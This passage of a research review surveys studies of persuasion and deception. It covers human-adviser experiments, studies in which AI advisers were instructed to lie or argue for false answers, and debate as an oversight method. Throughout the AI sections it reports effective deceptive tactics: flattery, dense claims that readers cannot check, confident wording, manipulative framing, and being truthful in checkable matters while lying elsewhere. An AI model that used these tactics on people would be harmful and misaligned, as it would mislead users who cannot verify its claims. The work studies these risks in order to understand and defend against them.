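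Some speakers escape the penalty because nobody can link their confidence to a specific claim. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked 444 people online to choose between a confident and a cautious candidate as their partner for a task in which good scores improved their chance of winning $50. Some participants read each candidate's claims about a practice round. Others watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their background. In the videos, the confident candidate sprawled across the chairs and spoke boldly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly. In both conditions, just over two thirds chose the confident candidate.

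Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average in the practice round. Support for the confident candidate fell from 68 to 40 per cent among those who had read a boast, but only from 69 to 67 per cent among those who had watched the videos. A repeat with 201 people and a different task gave much the same result. The one exception Tenney and colleagues found was that a confident manner did backfire when it was clearly tied to a claim people could check. A written conversation has no posture or tone of voice, but a writer can still sound authoritative while avoiding definite claims that might later prove false.

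### The listener has to find out

All these corrections happened because the researchers told participants about the error. Sah and colleagues tested what happens when participants are not told. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, received advice, and could then revise their estimates. They could win prizes for accuracy. They believed that their adviser had seen full-body pictures, but the researchers had written the advice. Some advisers were always right about the weight range and others were always wrong. Some claimed about 95 per cent confidence and others about 30 per cent.

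The researchers measured persuasion as the distance a person moved divided by the distance to the advice. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 pounds out of 20, or 75 per cent of the way. In the second of their two studies, 377 people got feedback on their adviser free of charge, got none, or could buy it with a lottery ticket. These are the average movements towards the advice:

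| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free after every photograph | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| One lottery ticket each time | 77% | 54% |

With free feedback, people moved 82 per cent of the way towards accurate advisers and 53 per cent towards inaccurate ones, and the gap in influence between confident and unsure advisers was small enough to be due to chance. Without feedback, they moved 77 per cent of the way towards right answers and 79 per cent towards wrong ones, so they could not tell good advice from bad and followed the confident advisers.

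On average, people rated the credibility of a confident adviser whose accuracy they could not check at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for an adviser they knew to be accurate. Yet they moved about equally far towards the advice of each. Asking people whether they trust a source may therefore understate its influence on them.

Confidence also discouraged checking. Participants who had to pay for feedback could buy it up to five times. On average, they bought it 1.6 times with an unsure adviser and 0.6 times with a confident one. Declining could be reasonable, because feedback cost a ticket, half the most that anyone could win on a photograph, and came too late to change that answer. But the price was the same for both kinds of adviser, and false claims did more harm when made confidently.

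The inaccurate advisers in this study were easy to identify with feedback because they were wrong five times in a row. A careful deceiver would be right about everything the listener could check and lie only about something the listener could not. The good track record would then increase trust in the lie. However, Jones and colleagues cite studies in which people learned to discount bad advisers without feedback, for instance when the advisers' guesses were much less accurate than their own. That protection depends on the listener's own knowledge, so it should weaken as the speaker's knowledge increasingly exceeds the listener's.

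### Expert sources and the Dr Fox lecture

People often rely on a speaker's reputation when they don't know the speaker's track record. Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of experiments and found that the persuasive advantage of sources who seem expert and trustworthy depends on the message and the audience, and sometimes disappears. Deferring to experts, like relying on the confidence heuristic, is usually sensible, but it makes people vulnerable to speakers who only appear to be experts.

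Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly showed in *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973) that an impostor can impress professional educators. They hired an actor, gave him impressive but false credentials, and introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He lectured on game theory in the education of physicians, a subject he knew nothing about. The researchers coached him to fill the talk and his answers to questions with double talk, invented words, contradictions and jokes. The 55 listeners, who included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other educators, heard the lecture live or on video. They gave mostly favourable answers on a questionnaire afterwards, and one claimed to have read Dr Fox's publications.

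This study does not prove that experts are easy to fool, although commentators often present it that way. The listeners were experts in other fields, and a mathematician who worked on game theory might have noticed the nonsense within minutes. The study also had no comparison group that heard a sound lecture or a dull speaker, so it cannot separate the effect of the credentials from that of the actor's charm.

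The questionnaire also did not show that anybody had acquired a false belief about game theory. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original video to students, who again rated the lecture favourably but, when asked directly, generally said they had not learned anything. People can enjoy a performance and still notice that it taught them nothing. A capable persuader's falsehood would be harder to notice because it would be surrounded by real content.

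### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They believed 61 per cent of the true statements and 53 per cent of the lies, a lean towards belief that fits truth-default theory.

This small gap is of little use when lies are rare. If five statements in a hundred were lies, a listener with these rates would catch two or three of them and wrongly suspect 37 honest statements, so acting on every suspicion would mostly offend honest people.

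Police officers and other professionals whose work involves catching liars did no better than other people in Bond and DePaulo's analysis. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites research in which police officers nevertheless became more confident of their ability to detect lies as they gained experience, and notes that feedback in ordinary life tends to be patchy, late and biased. An officer who wrongly believes a suspect may never find out. A lack of feedback also kept Sah and colleagues' participants from recognising bad advisers, but here it affects people's judgement of their own skill.

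Hartwig and Bond (2011) examined why people are poor at detecting lies in another set of meta-analyses, *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* They concluded that the main problem is a lack of good clues, because liars and honest people behave much alike. They also found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. If so, fluent and knowledgeable speakers are more likely to be believed, whether or not they are honest.

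These experiments may underestimate how well people detect lies. Most of the liars were following a researcher's instructions and had little to lose, so they had less reason to feel guilt or fear that might give them away. Higher stakes do not clearly make lies easier to detect, though. Bond and DePaulo found that people who are motivated to be believed look more deceptive whether or not they are lying, which also makes honest people harder to recognise. But few laboratory incentives come close to a prison sentence or the loss of a business, so the question remains open for serious lies.

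The experiments also prevented the judges from checking claims the way people do outside the laboratory. A typical judge watched a short clip of a stranger and could not ask a question, look up a record or wait to see what happened. In *How People Really Detect Lies*, Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked students to recall a lie they had uncovered. Most had found out from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often long after the lie, and very few had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. The study covered only lies that had been discovered, so it cannot show how many went unnoticed. It does suggest that access to independent evidence is the best protection for a police officer or a doctor, and that a score of 54 per cent on video clips is a poor guide to how often they would be deceived when they have such evidence.

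## Experiments with AI advisers on questions that have a right answer

In the experiments with human advisers, people usually discounted a bad adviser only after someone told them about the adviser's errors. Jones and colleagues tested whether this is also true of AI advisers, which can defend a wrong answer fluently and reply to each objection.

One of their questions is whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when a person sitting in a canoe drops a rock from the canoe into the pool. It goes down, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. When the researchers tried out the questions on students, only 19 per cent got this one right.

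### Advisers that are always wrong

Participants discussed five of the 30 questions with an adviser by text message, for at most five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to build rapport and to lie if that helped. The researchers told participants only that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers tested whether its earlier record affected how many people it persuaded then.

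The 123 students in the first experiment found out the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, their average confidence was only 21 per cent. They had learned from the feedback, since 95 per cent accepted advice from an adviser that had been right four times in a row, but 61 per cent still accepted it from one that had been wrong four times in a row. Guessing would account for about 40 per cent.

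The second experiment repeated this with 128 students, who received no feedback. About nine in ten accepted the adviser's final answer, whether its earlier advice had been right or wrong.

These students may have given way because they had no firm opinion to defend. To test this, the third experiment, with 420 students, used as its fifth question the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the adviser won over 67 per cent of students if it had been right before and 21 per cent if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent. Chance could easily explain that last difference, so the result shows that students without feedback could not tell good advisers from bad ones, not that they preferred bad ones.

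These are the shares of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question:

| Fifth question and adviser | Feedback | Right before | Right half the time | Wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure, AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct, AI | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct, AI | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
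| Participant fairly sure, AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Participant fairly sure, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The last two rows come from the fourth experiment, which compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human adviser's 65 per cent. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record, 83 per cent accepted the AI's answer and 50 per cent accepted the human's. People trusted the AI from the start and lost that trust only when they saw it fail.

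The human advisers were other participants recruited online, and often knew no more than the people they advised. This may explain why a good record helped them so little. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Feedback could confirm that such an adviser had the right answer, but the explanation gave people little reason to rely on the adviser's next answer. The comparison therefore shows that a knowledgeable AI persuades people more than an ordinary person does, but it doesn't show whether the AI would persuade them more than an expert, such as a physics teacher, would.

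People sometimes followed an adviser they considered unreliable. In the first experiment, students rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most accepted its final answer. They also could not tell why it was wrong, and thought it about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. This matters outside the laboratory because a user who attributes false advice to ignorance of physics has no reason to distrust the same system about money.

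Participants may have been easier to persuade because they earned nothing for right answers and the researchers measured their beliefs straight after the conversation. The first three experiments used psychology undergraduates at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth used American adults with an average age of 37 but always gave them feedback, so only the student experiments support the finding that people cannot recognise a bad AI adviser without feedback.

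### When the truth has an advantage

If people can tell from an argument itself that it is wrong, they don't need feedback. To test whether they can, Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and the participant could not work out the answer from the AI's track record. The AI persuaded participants 81 per cent of the time when it argued for the true answer and 71 per cent of the time when it argued for the false one, a truth advantage of 10 percentage points.

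This average combines very different results for confident and unsure participants. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the truth advantage at about 1 point for people who were 50 per cent sure of their first answer and about 17 points for people who were 90 per cent sure. Almost all of the difference came from people who were right to begin with. The AI's estimated chance of talking them out of the right answer was 82 per cent if they were 50 per cent sure and 60 per cent if they were 90 per cent sure. People who were confidently wrong were persuaded nearly as often as people who were unsure.

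People resist a false argument best when they already know the answer, which is when they least need an adviser. They also cannot simply trust their own confidence. Participants were wrong in 45 per cent of the answers they gave with at least 90 per cent confidence, although the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult questions.

Conversation seems to give true answers their advantage over false ones. Some students in the third experiment received only a one-line hint naming the adviser's answer. On the final question, hints persuaded 17 per cent of students, while conversations persuaded 42 per cent. Among students who got no feedback, true hints in the earlier rounds were no more persuasive than false ones, whereas conversations persuaded 81 per cent when the answer was true and 48 per cent when it was false.

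One reason may be that some false answers are hard to defend at length. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, and the participant has to say when it was half its final size. The answer is day nine, but GPT-4.5 sometimes had to argue for day five, and it gave up in 54 per cent of those conversations. When Jones and colleagues left out every conversation in which the AI gave up, the overall truth advantage shrank enough that chance could just about explain it, although the link with people's confidence remained.

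A stronger model might abandon its position less often. GPT-5 never did so in its 702 conversations, whereas GPT-4.5 did in 4.6 per cent of the conversations where it defended a false answer to the same questions. GPT-5 also used more misleading statements when arguing for something false. But the researchers also changed the participants and parts of the procedure, so these differences are only weak evidence about the effect of capability.

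Human advisers had more trouble than GPT-5 arguing for false answers. On the final question they succeeded 65 per cent of the time with true answers and 33 per cent with false ones, compared with 78 and 63 per cent for GPT-5. They did worst, at 26 per cent, when they had to argue for a false answer after giving the right one. When they believed the false answer, they succeeded 43 per cent of the time. People apparently find it hard to argue well for something they think is untrue. Listeners used to that weakness in human liars may expect it from an AI system that does not have it. However, the experiment was too small to establish that the advantage of arguing for a true answer differs between human and AI advisers.

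### Flattery, careful thinking and knowledge

Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label the tactics in each conversation, after checking its labels against those of human coders. Flattery was the tactic most clearly associated with successful persuasion. When the AI flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, even after controlling for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. Flattery was also not essential, since GPT-5 was highly persuasive despite flattering people in only 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

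Participants who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were slightly harder to persuade. A person one standard deviation above the average on this trait was about 4 percentage points less likely to accept the adviser's answer.

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found the reverse. They had 770 Italian adults talk to an AI system once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. People's convictions stayed fairly stable overall, but those with a higher need for cognition reported changing their opinions more. The two results could both be true if people who enjoy thinking engage more with all arguments, which would help them resist a bad argument about a canoe and make them more open to a reasonable one about climate policy.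 The measures also differed. Carrillo and colleagues asked people how much their views had changed, while Jones and colleagues recorded whether people switched answers.

Students who rated themselves as more experienced in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but they were no harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues suggest that a willingness to think carefully may protect people more than expertise does. Their data can hardly settle this, because the students rated their own experience and only 3 per cent of the ratings were "advanced". A professional physicist would probably know the answer to the canoe question and be able to explain it.

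### Answers that sound sure

A person who cannot check an answer may judge it by how sure it sounds, as people do with human advisers. With a language model, researchers can compare how sure an answer sounds with the probability the model assigns to it. These probabilities are a reasonable guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches the reader. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each person estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was correct. Most participants knew little about the topics.

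In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people who read the models' ordinary explanations had rated the right answer higher only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were right more often than they were.

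In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied how long the explanations were. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers who take detail as a sign that an answer is well founded can therefore be misled by any system that writes more.

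Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged a model's answers more accurately in the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. They calculated this from existing responses and did not test an adviser that always worded its answers this way. The matched wording did not lead people to choose better answers themselves. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people picked the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to people who have no better one, unless they can look it up or ask someone else.

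Getting a model to choose honest wording may be difficult. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well language models put likelihoods and uncertainty into words. The models were generally consistent, but their words did not match the numbers well, especially for uncertainty. A model given a sound statistical estimate may therefore still describe it badly.

The advisers in these studies were wrong by accident, but a deceptive adviser could say "I am sure" whenever that served its purpose. Confident wording may also have less effect in a real argument. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, expressions of conviction did not explain why AI systems were more persuasive than people, perhaps because the participants had their own opinions and many factual claims to consider.

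### False explanations

An AI system can make a false answer convincing by sounding sure or by giving reasons for it. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". An AI system then gave an honest or deceptive verdict on each one, and participants could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only the verdicts, while others also saw explanations.

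False verdicts raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more when they came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, but this may be because beliefs had more room to move in the wrong direction, not because lies are inherently more convincing. A person who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down three after a deceptive one.

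*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used a design that largely avoids this problem. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, so their belief could shift either way, and an AI system then argued for or against it. The models persuaded people that such theories were true. The researchers then had the AI correct its false claims in a second conversation.

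Danry and colleagues found that people thought deceptive explanations less credible when they were logically invalid, meaning that the reasons would not support the conclusion even if they were true. The researchers therefore recommend teaching people to spot bad logic. But a capable deceiver can use valid logic with false premises. The researchers imagine a chatbot that blames vaccine production for climate change and claims that two of the processes involved, lyophilisation and chromatography, release greenhouse gases. Manufacturers use both, but there is no evidence that either contributes significantly to emissions. Knowing logic would not help someone find this error if they did not know how vaccines are made.

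This may be why the two main studies of deceptive messages differ on who is protected. Danry and colleagues found that a habit of questioning one's first intuition (cognitive reflection) did not necessarily reduce the effect of deceptive explanations. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, found that people who scored low on cognitive reflection were more vulnerable, particularly to messages that changed the subject or framed it manipulatively, which are tricks a reader can notice without knowing the facts.

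Yeo and colleagues sorted 3,360 AI-written messages by type of deception and tested the effects of eight types on 602 people. Manipulated information and appeals to uncertainty worked best, especially when the message contradicted what the reader believed. These two tactics also had a particularly large effect on people who knew little about the topic. One message supported allowing the sale of cultured meat and cited a study that found it would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 82 to 87 per cent. The message left out that such reductions are not yet technically feasible, an omission that only a reader who knew something about the industry could have noticed.

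In a smaller part of the study, ten people thought aloud as they read. The overall story often persuaded them even when they distrusted particular details, so doubting an AI system's statistics may not stop a person from accepting its conclusion. The topics were contested, however, and changing one's opinion on them is not in itself an error.

Explanations can mislead people even when nobody intends it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to judge from a few facts whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right about 70 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

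Explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often, and did not make their decisions measurably more accurate. For example, if 70 per cent of predictions are right, and an explanation persuades people to follow 5 more of every 100 right predictions and 5 more of every 100 wrong ones, overall accuracy rises by only 2 percentage points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2). Participants learned the right answer after every decision, but people can't tell which predictions to reject just from knowing how often an adviser is right.

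### Arguing back

If true claims have an advantage because people can discuss them, that advantage depends on listeners taking part in the discussion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung that suggest people take part less when they think they are talking to a machine. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI chatbot, and others believed they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote every reply and argued against whatever position the participant had taken first.

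People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to their seeing little point in arguing. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said that it had no real opinions or that somebody had programmed its position. When another person disagrees with us, we often want to change their mind, and trying to do so reminds us of our own reasons.

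It is less clear whether this also happens with factual questions. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, about half of the people with a human adviser wrongly thought it was an AI, and they were about as likely to accept the adviser's answer as those who guessed correctly. That comparison is weaker than Tomaino's because the researchers did not control what people believed, and an adviser's messages may have affected both the guess and whether people accepted the answer. The wish to change the other side's mind may also matter less when both sides know there is a right answer.

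### A second AI on the other side

If people do not raise objections themselves, another AI system could raise them. In a set-up researchers call debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model that knows less than they do decides which is right. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, as the AI advisers did in the study by Jones and colleagues.

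The results from those advisers show how badly consultancy can work. When the AI disagreed with people, they accepted its answer 81 per cent of the time if it was true and rejected it 29 per cent of the time if it was false. If the AI is equally likely to argue for the true or the false answer, people are right 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

According to Jones and colleagues, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that the truth had a stronger advantage in debate than in consultancy, and that in consultancy this advantage shrank as the AI became better at arguing. A very persuasive single adviser can make a case for anything, but in a debate an opponent can point out what is wrong with that case.

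When Jones and colleagues' AI advisers argued for a false answer, they made false statements in 94 per cent of conversations and misleading statements in 68 per cent, so an opposing AI would have had many statements to challenge. The misleading ones are harder to deal with, since even the researchers often disagreed about which statements were misleading. If one system says a statement is misleading and the other denies it, a judge may not know which to believe.

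Debate is not always safer than a single adviser. A judge who learned nothing from the debate and guessed would be right half the time. With the acceptance rates above, a judge with a single adviser would do worse than that only if the adviser argued for the false answer more than about 60 per cent of the time. If the adviser is mostly honest, debate is therefore worth using only if the true side wins clearly more than half of the debates.

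A simpler version has one model argue both sides. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Explanations that only supported the AI's answer produced a very high rate, and explanations that gave the answer's merits and faults produced the lowest. Participants, unlike those of Jones and colleagues, had a stake in judging the answers correctly. But this method relies on the model to describe the faults in its own answer honestly. A deceptive model could list trivial objections and leave out the serious one, whereas a separate opponent has an incentive to find it.

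Debate may help less when one debater is far more capable than the other, because the weaker one may miss the flaw in a false argument. The judge is then in much the same position as with a single adviser. Jones and colleagues recommend testing debate on everyday factual questions like the ones they used.

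## Trials of AI against human persuaders

The human advisers who did worse than GPT-5 in the study by Jones and colleagues were ordinary volunteers who often didn't know the answers. People who know the subject, have practised and can win money are a harder test for an AI.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled a small number of earlier studies and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Results varied widely between studies, and most of the variation was associated with differences in the model, the topic and the design of the conversation. The average is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a recent model would be in a long conversation.

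### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for human persuaders who would be hard to beat. In three of their four experiments, persuadees discussed a British policy proposal by text for about 15 minutes. Software randomly assigned each one to an AI system or a human arguing for the proposal, or to a control group. Persuadees did not know whether their partner was human. Across all four experiments, 6,923 persuadees held 18,978 conversations.

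The researchers began with ordinary online workers, and also recruited tournament winners, competitive debaters and fundraising canvassers. In the four-round tournament, 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds, and roughly the top tenth were invited to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues they expected to argue best, and every other group used the same issues. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could win up to £1,000.

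| Human persuaders | Preparation | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | About 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues supplied a week ahead | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

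The AI systems moved people by about 13 percentage points in each comparison. Skill and preparation helped the humans, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of the ordinary workers, but even the debaters had less than two thirds of the AI's effect.

The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments, because an average could conceal a few highly persuasive individuals. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 pp, against an AI average of 13.9 pp in those experiments. These individual estimates were adjusted towards the group's average because each person held only a limited number of conversations. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were above the AI's by a statistically significant margin. Chance alone would produce about 16 if every human were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

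### Coaching the humans and slowing down the AI

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI from both sides. They invited the debaters back, and 43 spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's view, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

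The debaters then wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they became only 1.0 percentage points more persuasive, which could be due to chance. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead of them. Eight hours is not much training, so people might still be able to learn to do better. But these debaters had almost nine years of competitive experience on average, so a simple lack of practice is unlikely to explain the gap.

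Shortening the AI's messages and slowing its replies worked much better. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. When the researchers told some of the AI systems to write about 51 words per message and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 percentage points, and the data were compatible with anything from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 points in the AI's.

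The AI's advantage in these conversations therefore came largely from producing arguments faster. A reader would probably have found a short message from the slowed AI about as persuasive as one from a coached debater. But the constraint changed several things at once, because shorter messages contain less information and slower ones give the reader more time to think of objections.

The experiment's rules also limited the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A campaigner with a folder of prepared answers could send much more than 54 words at a time, so part of the AI's lead may be due to the chat interface.

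### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that speed mattered because it let the AI fit more facts into a conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or more than two a minute, while the slowed AI made about 12. When the AI was slowed, persuadees' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well their partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

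The researchers then compared 13 groups of conversations, including human and AI persuaders. The average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 was associated with about as much extra persuasion as going from 20 to 40. If that relationship is causal, a future system would gain less and less from each claim it added.

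The number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 per cent increase, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims more carefully or used them more skilfully. The researchers also did not randomly assign the number of claims, so something else about the persuaders who made more of them may have contributed.

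Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally closely associated with persuasion. The number of accurate claims on its own accounted for only 75 per cent of the variation between groups. Persuadees seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether persuadees felt that the partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling that they had learned a lot.

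The likely reason is that the claims were hard to check. A person who reads that a policy cut costs by 12 per cent in Denmark can't tell from the sentence whether that is true, and three more claims would appear before they finished looking it up. Some people may have taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility, but they also suggest that each claim may add a little to the effect, or that having more claims makes it more likely that one will appeal to the reader. Their data don't show which explanation is right.

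### What people already knew

If the claims persuade people because they cannot check them, knowing the subject should offer some protection. The nearest evidence in these trials is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 percentage points for a persuadee who knew more about the issue beforehand than three quarters of participants, and 7.0 points for one who knew less than three quarters of them.

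But this measures AI's lead over humans, not resistance to AI, and the published figures could be the same whether or not well-informed people resist AI better. Suppose the AI moves poorly informed people by 14 pp and humans move them by 7 pp, a lead of 7 pp. Among well-informed people, the lead could shrink to 5.4 pp because the AI moves them by only 12.4 pp while humans still move them by 7 pp, which would mean they resist the AI a little better. The lead would also be 5.4 pp if the AI still moved them by 14 pp and humans moved them by 8.6 pp, although they would then resist the AI no better than poorly informed people do.

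The comparison is also among members of the public. Someone who knows more about British housing policy than three quarters of online volunteers is not necessarily a housing economist. These trials did not try to persuade a separate group of specialists, who might recognise that a figure is wrong or know which study contradicts it.

The AI's lead depended more on people's starting opinions than on their knowledge. It was 8.7 percentage points among people who began relatively opposed to the proposal and 3.7 among those who began relatively favourable. People who already agreed had less room to move up the scale, so one persuader could not beat another by as much.

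### Sounding certain

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, reached a different conclusion about what makes AI persuasive. They paid people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with a human persuader or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

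Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was assigned to argue for 67.5 per cent of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9 per cent of the time when it was a human. Claude's lead was larger when the assigned answer was wrong (45.7 against 35.4 per cent) than when it was right (88.6 against 85.1 per cent).

These rates imply a truth advantage of 43 percentage points for Claude and 50 for the humans, far more than the 10 points that Jones and colleagues found. Most of this advantage would exist without any arguments, because people who took the quiz alone were right 70 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, counted only conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant. The change from the solo score is a better test here. Claude raised accuracy to 82 per cent when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55 per cent when it argued for wrong ones.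 Someone who heard both kinds of argument equally often would have averaged about 69 per cent, no better than working alone.

Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because people became less willing to accept its wrong answers. People who had stayed at least 80 per cent sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it less often afterwards, because their own knowledge had shown them that it was unreliable. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way.

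To find out why Claude did better, the researchers counted "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally" that express the highest degree of something. Claude used more of them than the humans did, and persuaders who used more were more successful. This link accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead of roughly 8. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with the humans' 14, but message length no longer clearly mattered once the analysis controlled for the other features of wording.

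In the policy conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, by contrast, AI systems used fewer maximizers than human persuaders, so heavier use of them could not explain the AI's lead. The studies also used different models, and Hackenburg and colleagues had told theirs to concentrate on information. The type of question may matter too. A quiz chat lasted about two turns and dealt with something like a trivia question, for which there may be little evidence to give, so a reader might have to rely mainly on how confident the answer sounds. A 15-minute conversation about housing or immigration has room for dozens of facts.

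Neither analysis settles whether sounding certain makes AI more persuasive, because neither randomly assigned the wording, and Liu and colleagues describe theirs as exploratory. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more than Claude but was less persuasive, and its overall lead over the human persuaders from the first experiment could have been due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues did assign the wording, and found that "I am sure" made readers more confident in an answer. So sounding certain probably helps AI persuade people on factual questions when they have little else to judge by, but it probably isn't necessary.

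### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Hackenburg and colleagues could compare accurate and inaccurate claims only after the conversations. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) changed what the AI could say. It is the latest version of the study described earlier in which an AI system argued for or against conspiracy theories. Its four experiments had 3,996 American participants and no human persuaders. The researchers fact-checked the theories and rated 91 per cent of them false.

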